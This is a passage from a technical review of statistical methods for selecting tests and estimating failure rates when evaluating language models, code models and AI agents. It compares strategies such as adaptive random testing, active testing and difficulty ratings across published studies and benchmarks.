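The calculation also assumes that each test fails with probability θ, which is generally false when a tester chooses the tests. If a tester runs 100 tests from the 900 lower-risk inputs in the example, there is about a 12% chance that all of them pass. The formula would then put θ below 3%, although θ is 4.8%. The 3% bound is correct only for the 900 lower-risk inputs, which have a failure rate of 2%. A developer would make a worse mistake by collecting 300 failing inputs, editing the prompt until all of them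 pass, and concluding from those passes that new inputs fail less than 1% of the time.

Finding no failures in n tests chosen for their high risk is more encouraging. If each test really was at least as likely to fail as a random input, 3/n would still be a valid upper bound on the failure rate. But the result can't confirm that the risk score works, because a score that misses an unexpected kind of failure could also lead to tests that find none. OpenAI notes in a September 2026 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

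### Thirteen strategies on code models

Asgari and colleagues tested 17 code models that detect duplicated functions (clones), security vulnerabilities or technical debt. They compared 13 strategies for choosing tests, and measured how well each one found failures and estimated the failure rate on the same samples. Twelve strategies used a score for each input, and the other was simple random sampling. The researchers repeated every combination 30 times at each budget from 50 to 800 tests, for a total of 43,350 runs per budget.

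Of the seven scores tried, which the paper calls features, four use the model's output probabilities. Confidence, for example, is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over all the answers. The other three use the model's internal values. One of these, DSA, is high when an input lies far from training examples of the class the model predicted and close to examples of another class.

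The strategies use the scores differently:

- KCenterHT sorts inputs into groups with similar scores, choosing the groups to cover the whole range, and samples at random within each group.
- PPSsys and RHC-S give riskier inputs a higher chance of selection, and don't run any input twice.
- DeepEST chooses tests one at a time, favouring inputs related to those it has already selected, with some random exploration.
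- MCUCB moves tests towards groups where it has seen many failures or is still uncertain.

Each of them has an estimator meant to correct for the selection. The table shows results with 200 tests. The error is the root mean squared error, which equals the standard error for an unbiased estimate.

| Task | Strategy and feature | Error, in points | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Random sampling | 2.5 | 41 |
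| | KCenterHT, confidence | 1.9 | 42 |
| | PPSsys, DSA | 1.9 | 58 |
| | RHC-S, DSA | 9.4 | 97 |
| Technical debt | Random sampling | 3.4 | 80 |
| | KCenterHT, DSA | 2.1 | 80 |
| | MCUCB, DSA | 4.0 | 126 |
| | PPSsys, DSA | 9.3 | 115 |
| | RHC-S, DSA | 13.2 | 119 |
| Vulnerabilities | Random sampling | 3.4 | 77 |
| | KCenterHT, entropy | 2.8 | 76 |
| | PPSsys, DSA | 11.5 | 82 |
| | DeepEST, DeepGini | 8.4 | 95 |

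KCenterHT gives the best or nearly the best estimates of the failure rate but finds no more failures than random sampling. On technical debt, random sampling would need about 420 tests to match KCenterHT's error of 2.1 points. RHC-S does nearly the opposite; on clones, it finds more than twice as many failures as random sampling, but its estimate has nearly four times the error.

On the clone task, PPSsys with DSA finds more failures than random sampling and estimates the failure rate more accurately. So does 2-UPS, which picks a risky group first and then a random input from it (2.0 points of error and 57 failures found). But on the other two tasks, PPSsys with DSA has about three times the error of random sampling. A tester who chose it because of the clone results would have got a badly wrong estimate of a technical debt model's failure rate.

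MCUCB's result on technical debt may be the most useful compromise in the table. It found 58% more failures than random sampling, with an error only 0.6 points higher. GBS is a more cautious option that repeatedly adds a test to the group where it should reduce uncertainty most. When guided by MDSA, another score based on internal values, GBS was at least as good as random sampling at both finding failures and estimating the failure rate in all three tasks. The gains were small. GBS found 42, 88 and 78 failures, while random sampling found 41, 80 and 77. Some of the extra failures may be repeats, because GBS can draw the same input twice.

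In the study, PPSsys and a strategy called Balanced draw samples in the same way and differ only in the formula, so comparing them directly tests the self-normalised estimator. PPSsys uses Horvitz–Thompson and Balanced uses the self-normalised version. Over the 21 combinations of task and feature, each had the lower error 10 times and they tied once. Horvitz–Thompson gave the worst result, an error of 34.9 points with DeepGini on clones, where the self-normalised version's error was 6.3 points.

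The results for a strategy called Pivotal look wrong. Pivotal is supposed to favour risky inputs in much the same way as PPSsys, and the expected number of failures depends only on each input's chance of selection, so the two should find similar numbers. On technical debt with DSA, however, Pivotal found 62 failures, fewer than random sampling, while PPSsys found 115. Pivotal's errors were also large, between 12 and 33 points. The experiment may have used different selection probabilities from those described, which could explain both problems.

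Asgari and colleagues report that the strategies' rankings were largely stable for budgets from 50 to 800 tests. Across all budgets, KCenterHT and a similar strategy called D²Strat were significantly better than the others at estimating the failure rate, while DeepEST and RHC-S ranked highest for finding failures. However, all but one of the 17 models failed on at least 24% of inputs, so the results may not apply to models that rarely fail.

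### Sentiment classifiers

The model in an earlier study failed less often. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. It got between 8% and 11% of the inputs wrong on three datasets. With 200 tests and confidence as the feature, the average number of failures was:

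| Strategy | SST-2 | IMDb, 3,000 reviews | IMDb, 50,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| GBS | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| DeepEST | 36 | 72 | 76 |
| SSRS | 70 | 79 | 79 |

SSRS found roughly four times as many failures as random sampling, but its estimates were the worst of the seven strategies. It divides the inputs into groups by score, then gives more tests to groups whose scores vary more. A group of inputs on which the model is always very confident would get few tests, even though it might be large and include some mistakes. That would have the same effect as the 95-and-5 division in the earlier example, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

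GBS and random sampling gave some of the best estimates. The researchers recommend DeepEST as a compromise because it found many failures and its error was low. The later study of code models gives less support for this recommendation, because DeepEST's error there was 4.9 to 9.6 points, depending on the task and feature, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for random sampling.

The SUPS strategy recorded even more failures than SSRS on SST-2, with 85 in 200 tests, but this count may include repeats because SUPS can select the same input more than once. At 800 tests it recorded an average of 350 failures, although the whole SST-2 pool has only about 141 failing inputs. Repeats don't harm its estimate of θ, since the estimator accounts for them, but a developer learns little from seeing the same wrong label again.

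High confidence means low risk, so a strategy that favours high scores will avoid failures unless the tester first reverses the confidence score. RHC-S guided by confidence found 13, 17 and 19 failures on the three datasets, fewer than random sampling, which is what an unreversed score would produce. In the study of code models, the researchers reversed the score, and RHC-S with confidence found twice as many clone failures as random sampling.

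### Active testing of language models

Machine-learning researchers have worked on the estimation problem under the name "active testing". A second model, the surrogate, predicts which inputs would be most informative, and people label only those. The budget is a number of labels, so most of these methods suit testing where checking an answer costs much more than running a model.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, select inputs on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree. They estimate the average log loss, which penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, instead of the failure rate. Their estimator, LURE, gives the m-th of M tests from a pool of N inputs the weight:

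weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability of choosing that input at that step. If every remaining input is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. For the first of 100 tests from a pool of 1,000, an input with twice the average chance of selection gets a weight of 0.55, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.1. A single high-loss input that was unlikely to be chosen can therefore change the estimate substantially.

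On four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

Active testing estimated the loss poorly in one case, when the larger version was both the surrogate and the tested model on SST-2. Of the 45 inputs with the highest loss, the researchers found that 75% had wrong labels, so a search for surprising failures had again led to the oracle's mistakes. The problem disappeared once they removed the inputs with a loss above a stricter limit.

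Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to free-text answers, from which a program extracts the model's final choice, but it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because the surrogate sometimes gives a very low selection probability to a question that is hard for the tested model.

Their own method avoids individual weights. A smaller surrogate model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest are split into four equal groups by how much the answers vary. The method then divides the labels among the groups using a version of Neyman allocation, with the consistency of the surrogate's answers serving as an estimate of how much the results will vary in each group.

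With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, or the typical error by about 15%. It needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, 144 labels gave the precision that otherwise took 200. In a separate experiment on the same questions, dividing labels in proportion to group size gave a squared error 91% as large as random sampling did. The figure was 84% for their rule and 83% for Neyman allocation with the true variation. At 100 labels, their rule beat Neyman allocation, which should be ideal, by 5 percentage points, so small differences in these results are probably noise.

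*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) turns each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement about the tested model's second choice, then uses the model's uncertainty about that statement to select test questions. The best of its nine scoring rules had about 40% less squared error than random sampling on three sets of medical and science questions. That figure is probably optimistic, because the paper picked the best rule on the same questions it used to measure the error. Only one other rule beat random sampling overall. Selecting questions by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error, because models were often confident when they were wrong.

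These three research groups scored their methods on estimation, not on the number of failures they found. The method by Liu and colleagues is unlikely to find many extra failures because it adds a constant to the calculation to protect against bad guesses. This constant prevents any group of inputs from getting more than about 1.7 times as many tests per input as another.

### When one budget can serve both aims

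A single testing budget works best for both finding failures and estimating the failure rate when the score separates a small group with many failures from a large group with very few. Suppose only 1 of the 900 lower-risk inputs failed, instead of 18. With 100 tests, the tester would get the most precise estimate by using about 60 on the high-risk group. This would find about 18 failures and estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 3 failures and a standard error of 1.7 points for a random sample.

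Allocating tests to estimate θ well finds far fewer extra failures when failures are common in every group. If one group fails 30% of the time and another 60%, the best allocation for estimating θ gives the second group only 7% more tests per input. To find the most failures, a tester would take every test from the second group. Most of the code models had high failure rates, which may be why the strategies that estimated best found no more failures than random sampling.

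The tester also needs to know every input's chance of selection and keep the smallest chances from getting too low. In the example, putting 60 of the 100 tests in the high-risk group meets both conditions, but putting 95 there gives inputs outside the group too low a chance. If a procedure can't provide the probabilities, the tester has to estimate the failure rate from the random tests only, and decide how many failures to miss in exchange for that estimate.

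## Designing a fair comparison of testing procedures

If procedure A finds more failures than procedure B in 5 tests but fewer in 10, a researcher who wants A to win could report only the result at 5. The researcher could also choose the pool, the oracle or the baselines to favor A. Researchers can protect against this by fixing the budget and these other choices before they look at any outcomes.

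### Decisions to make first

The pool should contain the tests a real tester would have to choose from. Removing tests after seeing the results can change which procedure ranks first. In the airline experiment by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, uniform allocation spent about a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed. If the researchers had dropped those scenarios as uninformative, the adaptive rules would have lost much of their advantage.

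The oracle needs a fixed rule for turning outputs into verdicts, including the number of runs and the pass threshold. Keeping the outputs also helps, because if the oracle turns out to be unreliable, researchers can judge them again and repeat the comparison without new runs.

Researchers should also list several budgets, name one as the main budget, and plan to publish the whole detection curve. Asgari and colleagues made 200 tests their main budget because earlier studies had used about that many.

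The procedures' settings also belong on the list. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's contextual rule has a setting that controls how much weight it gives similar scenarios. They fixed it at 2 beforehand and tried 8, 16 and 32 as a separate check. The setting mattered only at 50 trials, the budget of their main result, so choosing the best value after seeing the results could have inflated that result.

### Baselines

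Every comparison needs random testing as a baseline, since a procedure can look good just because failures are easy to find. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, give the example of an award-winning paper on automatic bug fixing that had no random baseline. Its search began with 40 random candidate patches and improved them over ten rounds. In half of the cases, it needed at most 41 candidates on average, so it was typically finding a fix among the random patches, before it began improving them.

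A formula can sometimes replace simulated random runs. For example, a random order has an expected APFD of exactly 50% when each failing test counts once. Yoon and colleagues simulated random orders ten times per task on their larger pools, and the averages ranged from 47.0% to 53.1%. On the task that averaged 53.1%, one version of ART scored 43.6%, which is 9.5 percentage points below the simulated baseline but only 6.4 below the exact expected value of 50%.

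Comparing a complicated procedure with a trivial rule, such as running the longest prompts first, shows whether its results justify the complexity. The best trivial rule to use depends on how the procedures are scored. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury weight failures by impact, but none of their rules ranks scenarios by impact alone. Adding that rule would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the impact scores in advance.

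An ideal ordering, which uses the outcomes to put the best tests first, shows how much a procedure could still improve. In the airline experiment, all four adaptive rules came within 0.4% of the ideal total at 700 trials, so a comparison at that budget can't tell them apart.

### Replaying recorded outcomes

The cheapest way to give every procedure the same conditions is to run the whole pool once and replay the results. For tests with several recorded trials each, replay works as follows:

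1. Run every test several times, and record each verdict and cost.
2. Shuffle the recorded trials of each test, using a random seed.
3. Let a procedure choose a test, show it the next recorded verdict for that test, and continue until the budget runs out.
4. Give the other procedures the same shuffled trials, then repeat everything with new seeds.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed their 824 trials with 30 seeds. The experiments covered six rules and seven budgets, took about 15 minutes in total, and needed no new calls to the agent.

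Because all the procedures see the same shuffled trials, a researcher can compare them within each replicate (one pass with one seed), which removes the luck they share. Suppose two procedures' scores each have a standard deviation of 10 across replicates. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 14.1 if they are uncorrelated and 6.3 if their correlation is 0.8. With that correlation, one-fifth as many replicates give the same precision.

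Replay also makes it practical to repeat random procedures many times. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 16 papers from 2009 and found that half used only one run of their random algorithms on at least some problems. They recommend at least 1,000 runs where possible. At the speed of the airline experiment, 1,000 replicates would take about eight hours.

Replay can't test a procedure that writes new inputs, because a new input has no recorded outcome. Even a small change to an old prompt might change the result. Comparing such procedures requires new runs of the same model, a budget that includes writing the inputs, and a judge who doesn't know which procedure wrote each one. Replay is also limited to the recorded trials. In the airline experiment, a rule that called for 50 runs of one scenario had to move on to others after at most 17.

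### Absolute budgets and percentages of the pool

Yoon and colleagues selected percentages of each pool, while Asgari and colleagues chose fixed numbers of tests to fit within limited expert labour. At five minutes a check, an expert would need about an hour to check 1% of the technical debt pool, but nearly 350 hours to check 1% of the code pairs.

Stating the budget as a percentage of the test pool suits a team that reruns a fixed set of tests and has time for only part of it, such as a quarter. It also makes recall easier to compare between pools, because random testing at a given percentage has the same average recall on each.

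When budgets are set as fixed numbers of tests, a large budget can be uninformative on a small pool. A budget of 800 tests covers 64% of the technical debt pool, so a perfect procedure can find at most 1.6 times as many failures as random testing. The same budget covers only 0.2% of the code pairs. Asgari and colleagues therefore interpret the effect of the budget mainly within each task. A study can report both the number of tests and the percentage of the pool they cover without running any extra tests.

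### What counts as one observation

A significance test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the procedures were equally good. This probability is the p-value. Its meaning depends on what the researchers count as one observation:

| Test | Study | One observation | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Yoon and colleagues | The difference in average APFD between a procedure and random testing on one task | 46 |
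| Friedman, followed by Nemenyi | Asgari and colleagues | The ranking of all the strategies for one model at one budget | 85 |
| Paired t-test with Holm correction | Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | The difference between two rules in one replicate | 30 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the total rank of the gains with the total rank of the losses. Differences of +34, −14 and +3 points get ranks 3, 2 and 1, so the gains total 4 and the losses total 2. If the procedures were equally good, the two totals would usually be close. Over 46 tasks, the p-value was 0.007 for Yoon and colleagues' version of ART that measures distance by how well texts compress together. Since each task counts once, this result is evidence about how the procedure would perform on other tasks like these.

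The Friedman test ranks the strategies within each block, here one model at one budget, and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then gives a critical distance, the smallest difference in average rank between two strategies that counts as significant. Ranking keeps a model with thousands of failures from dominating the result, but it also discards how many more failures one strategy found than another.

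The 85 blocks come from 17 models, each tested at five budgets. Because the rankings changed little between budgets, the five blocks from one model mostly repeat the same evidence. The critical distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of blocks, so counting 85 blocks instead of 17 makes it about 2.2 times smaller. This can make a difference look significant when it wouldn't be with 17 blocks.

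The paired t-test divides the average difference between two rules by its standard error. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury ran 14 of these tests, comparing the contextual rule with two others at each of seven budgets. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 51%. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

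In their guide, Arcuri and Briand advise against the stricter Bonferroni correction, which would compare all 14 p-values with 0.05/14, and they object to its variants for similar reasons. They argue that a tester has to choose some procedure anyway, and that the correction gives researchers a reason to leave weaker comparisons out of their papers. They prefer that papers list every comparison with its p-value, so that readers who want a correction can apply one themselves.

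### More seeds or more tasks

The 30 replicates in the airline experiment all reshuffle the same recorded trials of one agent. More replicates would show more precisely which rule does best on those recordings, but would give no new information about other agents or other airlines' scenarios.

Suppose a procedure's true advantage over random testing varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the result of a single run on one task varies by another 9. If a study runs M tasks R times each, the standard error of its average advantage is:

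standard error for new tasks = √(9²/M + 9²/(M × R))

Only the second term applies to a claim about the tasks already in the study:

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 46 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 46 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

For a claim about new tasks, 46 runs on 46 tasks are more informative than 5,000 runs on five tasks. The 9-point variation between tasks is realistic, since the advantage of Yoon and colleagues' compression-based version varied by about that much. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, but benchmark tasks rarely are.

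Testing more agents on the same benchmark adds less evidence about a procedure than the number of agents suggests. A task with a vague description or a faulty test can make every agent fail. Some procedures, including those in *Evaluating More with Less*, also pick the same tasks for every agent. If such a procedure happens to pick several faulty tasks, it will score well on all the agents, and a statistical test that treats each agent as an independent observation will count that one lucky selection many times.

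If the results of n agents have pairwise correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 independent results. A researcher can avoid overcounting by averaging over the agents within each benchmark and treating each benchmark as one observation, although few studies have enough benchmarks for a powerful test. The nine technical debt models in Asgari and colleagues' study also share one pool.

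### Effect sizes

With enough replicates, almost any two procedures will differ significantly, so researchers also need to report the size of the difference. At 700 trials, the contextual rule scored 2.6 points lower than the simpler rule that multiplies failure rate by impact. The corrected p-value was about one in a million, but the difference was only 0.24% of the total, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury dismiss it as unimportant.

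Arcuri and Briand's guide recommends Vargha and Delaney's A₁₂, the probability that a run of the first procedure scores higher than a run of the second, with ties counting as half. Suppose two procedures find these numbers of failures in five runs each:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 12.2 |
| Second procedure | 8 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 10.4 |

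Pairing each run in the first row with each run in the second gives 25 pairs. The first procedure has the higher count in 18 of them and ties in one, so A₁₂ is 18.5/25 = 0.74. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither procedure tends to do better.

A₁₂ has no units, which helps when comparing results across programs where one needs ten tests to fail and another needs 100,000. But a procedure that always finds one more failure than its rival gets the same score of 1 as a procedure that always finds fifty more. For a tester with a fixed budget, the average gain of 1.8 failures is easier to weigh against the resources the procedure requires. A confidence interval for that gain is more informative than the p-value alone.

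### Common errors

Some studies report the best score at each budget as if a single procedure had achieved them all. In the airline experiment, the contextual rule scored highest at 50 trials, the simpler rule at 100, and ordinary Thompson sampling at 300. A curve drawn through those three scores would not show how any one of these procedures performs. To match it, a tester would need to know in advance which rule scores highest at each budget.

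Choosing the best of many versions on the test pool also inflates the winner's score. Asgari and colleagues combined 12 strategies with 7 features, giving 84 combinations per task. If all 84 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2.4 standard errors above the average by luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the combination on some tasks or models and report its score on others.

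Outcomes can also leak into the selection rule. A procedure may use the results of tests it has already run, but it shouldn't use the results of tests it hasn't chosen yet, even indirectly through a difficulty rating based on them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury computed their scenario features without any trial results. They did use each scenario's reference list of correct actions, so a tester without these lists couldn't compute the features in the same way.

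A procedure can beat random testing on average and still do worse on some tasks. Across Yoon and colleagues' 46 tasks, the compression-based version of ART had an average APFD 3.6 points above random, but the median gain was only 1.4 points. It scored below the random average on 17 tasks, and the largest shortfall was 14 points, on a set of logic puzzles. Those 17 tasks matter to a developer with a single prompt template, because the template could be like them.

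### How costs and failure rates changed the verdict on adaptive random testing

In the decade after ART appeared, many papers reported that it found a first failure in fewer tests than random testing did. In 2011, Arcuri and Briand objected to the high failure rates in these papers and pointed out that most of the papers ignored the time ART spends choosing tests. They ran almost ten trillion test cases on 3,727 mutants, which are copies of programs with a small deliberate error, made from 11 programs. To analyze where failing inputs lie, they kept the 780 mutants that were hardest to detect.

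*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) recounts a comparison of adaptive random testing (ART) and random testing on a mutant, a version of a program with a deliberate fault. The program classifies triangles, and the mutant failed on about one input in 66,000. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of tests they needed to find the failure, but ART took 47.7 minutes on average, while random testing took 10.3 milliseconds.

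Most of that time went to calculating distances. With the commonly used ten candidates for each new test, choosing n tests takes about 10 × n(n − 1)/2 distance calculations, so doubling the number of tests roughly quadruples the number of calculations.

Arcuri and Briand also worked out when ART would pay for itself if it halved the number of tests. Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average, so ART would need n = 1/(2θ) and would save the same number. Each saved test then has to pay for 10 × (n − 1)/2 distance calculations:

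| Failure rate θ | Tests saved | Distance calculations per saved test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015% (the triangle mutant) | 33,000 | 165,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 245 |
| 25% | 2 | 5 |

For the triangle mutant, running the program would have to take 165,000 times as long as one distance calculation. A call to a language model easily takes longer than 245 comparisons of short texts, so this objection is much weaker for language models.

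ART was significantly more likely than random testing to find a failure within 15 to 50 tests. But 50 random tests would catch the triangle mutant only 0.08% of the time, so even doubling that chance would be of little use.

In *Testing insights* (2011), Meyer, whose group had developed a version of ART, accepted part of the criticism. The group had reported that its version needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault, and Meyer agreed that time was the better measure. But Meyer objected to the mutants, because artificial errors tend to resemble typing mistakes, while the faults worth finding come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. If such faults cause failures more often than the hardest mutants do, the results on those mutants would overstate the time ART needs.

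Later researchers made choosing tests faster. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, search for an approximate nearest earlier test instead of the exact one. Biagiola and colleagues keep a running count of the short character sequences in all earlier tests and choose the candidate that would make the counts most varied. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of tests. By the same calculation, a test on the triangle mutant would need to take only about ten times as long as scoring one candidate.

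This version covered an average of four times as many unique targets as random testing on six web applications, where running a test took seconds and scoring a candidate took milliseconds. The targets are parts of the applications that the tests reached, so the experiment doesn't show how many more failures a tester would find.

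## How ways of choosing tests score, and what they cost

Two groups have tried adaptive random testing (ART) on language models and got different results. Yoon and colleagues found failures earlier with ART when testing prompt templates. Asgari and colleagues tried a version of ART on ten agent benchmarks and found about as many failures as with random testing. They found many more by using a judging model to rate each task's difficulty, but the difficult tasks also cost more to run.

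### Adaptive random testing on 46 prompt templates

Yoon and colleagues took 26 templates from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 20 from the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), whose tasks include sorting news stories and reviews. GPT-4o-mini answered up to 100 inputs for each BIG-Bench Hard task, and GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 for each P3 task.

Since ART looks for tests far from the earlier ones, the result depends on how it measures the distance between two texts. The researchers tried three kinds of distance. Normalised compression distance (NCD) uses the fact that two similar texts take up less space when a program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, then:

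NCD = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two invitations compress to 200 and 240 bytes separately and to 290 bytes together. Their distance is (290 − 200)/240, or about 0.38. The distance would be close to 0 for two copies of the same text and close to 1 for two unrelated texts.

The 2-gram distance compares how often each pair of neighbouring characters or words appears in the two texts. The third distance uses Sentence-BERT, an embedding model that turns a sentence into numbers meant to represent its meaning. Yoon and colleagues also tested an older method, test set diameter (TSDm), which applies the compression idea to a whole set of inputs. It starts with the full pool and repeatedly removes the input that adds the least variety to the rest.

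The table gives each method's APFD minus that of random testing, calculated from the paper's results for the 46 tasks.

| Method | Average gain, all tasks | BIG-Bench Hard | P3 | Best task | Worst task | Tasks below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, compression | 3.6 points | 4.7 | 2.2 | +34.3 | −14.3 | 17 |
| Test set diameter | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | +30.2 | −14.0 | 18 |
| ART, 2-grams | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | +19.0 | −15.0 | 21 |
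| ART, Sentence-BERT | 0.3 | −1.4 | 2.4 | +16.5 | −24.5 | 17 |

The paper gives the compression version's average improvement as 7.24% and its maximum as 34.3%, but these figures appear to be on different scales. The average seems to be a relative improvement, since the average gain of 3.6 points is about 7% of random testing's average APFD of 49.9. The maximum is the difference in points between 82.6 and 48.3 on one task, which is a relative improvement of 71%.

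A gain of one APFD point means that the average failing test runs earlier by 1% of the pool. In a pool of 100 tests, the average gain moved a typical failing test three or four places earlier. Nearly half of the total gain came from three tasks, and without them the average would be 2.0 points. Test set diameter, like the compression version, was significantly better than random testing (p = 0.014), but the other two methods were not.

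No distance worked well everywhere:

| Task | Random | Compression | 2-grams | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a destination | 48.3 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 |
| Balancing brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 26.1 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 50.1 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 66.6 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
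| Reasoning about coloured objects | 48.6 | 40.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Sentence-BERT does badly on tasks where meaning matters little, since a string of brackets has no meaning to represent. That could explain a score close to random, but not the 26.1 on counting objects. There, Sentence-BERT consistently put the passing tests first, so reversing its order would have raised the score to 73.9.

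Input length may explain some of these results. A long list of objects is probably harder to count than a short one, and compression distance tends to be large between a long text and a short one. A method that appears to benefit from choosing varied inputs could therefore be benefiting from choosing long ones. The study has no baseline that runs the longest inputs first, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of variety from the effect of length.

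Picking the best of the three distances for each task would raise ART's average gain from 3.6 to 5.9 points. This is an upper limit, because the tester would need the results to choose the distance. Yoon and colleagues propose predicting the right distance from the inputs or the prompt, but have not built a predictor. On eight of the tasks, all three distances did worse than random testing.

One variant measures distance only from tests that passed, but this made little difference. It raised the compression version's APFD on 32 of the 46 tasks, by an average of only 0.96%, or about half a point if that is a relative increase. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.007) because it was fairly consistent.

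The selected inputs also produced more varied replies than random testing did. With 50 tests, the outputs contained 9.5% more distinct words for the compression version and 4.8% more for Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT hardly improved failure detection, so more varied replies don't necessarily mean more failures.

### Fourteen ways of choosing agent tasks

Asgari and colleagues used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each benchmark, so they could score any selection of tasks without running an agent. They compared 14 methods at budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of the tasks. Seven adapt ideas from regression testing, six estimate how difficult each task is, and one is random testing.

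The method that found the most failures overall has a judging model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate each task from 1 to 4 on five measures. For coding tasks, these are how hard it will be to find the code that needs changing, how large the change will be, how much reasoning it takes, how complex the checks are, and how hard the problem is to reproduce. The method puts the ratings on a common scale, adds them up and runs the tasks with the highest totals first. It doesn't give the judge any agent's results or the reference solution.

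The table shows failures found with 20% of each benchmark's tasks. Each figure is the median over the agents.

| Benchmark | Failure rate | Tasks run | Random | ART | Longest first | Five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 27% | 100 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 33% | 60 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 52% | 33 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
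| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 60% | 10 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 61% | 62 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command line) | 63% | 18 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 64% | 48 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| SWE-bench Mini (software repair) | 72% | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73% | 122 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 106.5 | 109.0 |
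| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 77% | 9 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Choosing tests with the five ratings found more failures than random testing on every benchmark, though SWE-bench Mini isn't independent evidence because its 50 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, it found 53 failures, or 39% of all the GPT 5.2 Codex agent's failures there, for a lift of 1.95 out of a possible 3.7. The number of failures in 100 random tasks has a standard deviation of 4.0, by the variance formula for sampling without replacement. The 53 failures are about 6.5 standard deviations above the random-testing average, far too many to attribute to chance.

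Running the tasks with the longest descriptions first is a much simpler rule that requires no judging model, and on some benchmarks it did about as well as the ratings. It found 106.5 failures on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 109 for the ratings, and did slightly better than the ratings on CORE-Bench Hard. The ratings had a clear advantage on SWE-bench Verified, USACO, TerminalBench and GAIA.

The method found only 34 failures on SWE-bench Verified when it used a single difficulty rating instead of five. Ties may be part of the reason, because a scale from 1 to 4 gives many of the 500 tasks the same score, and the method breaks ties by the benchmark's original order. When the researchers spread the selection across different kinds of tasks within each score, the method found 46 failures with the single rating.

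The five ratings helped most among the tasks they ranked highest. Going by the medians for SWE-bench Verified, 29 of the first 50 tasks failed, then 24 of the next 50, but only 41 (27%) of the following 150. A task picked at random from the 400 left after the first 100 would have failed about 21% of the time. Joining the medians at the three budgets with straight lines gives an APFD of about 63%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67.

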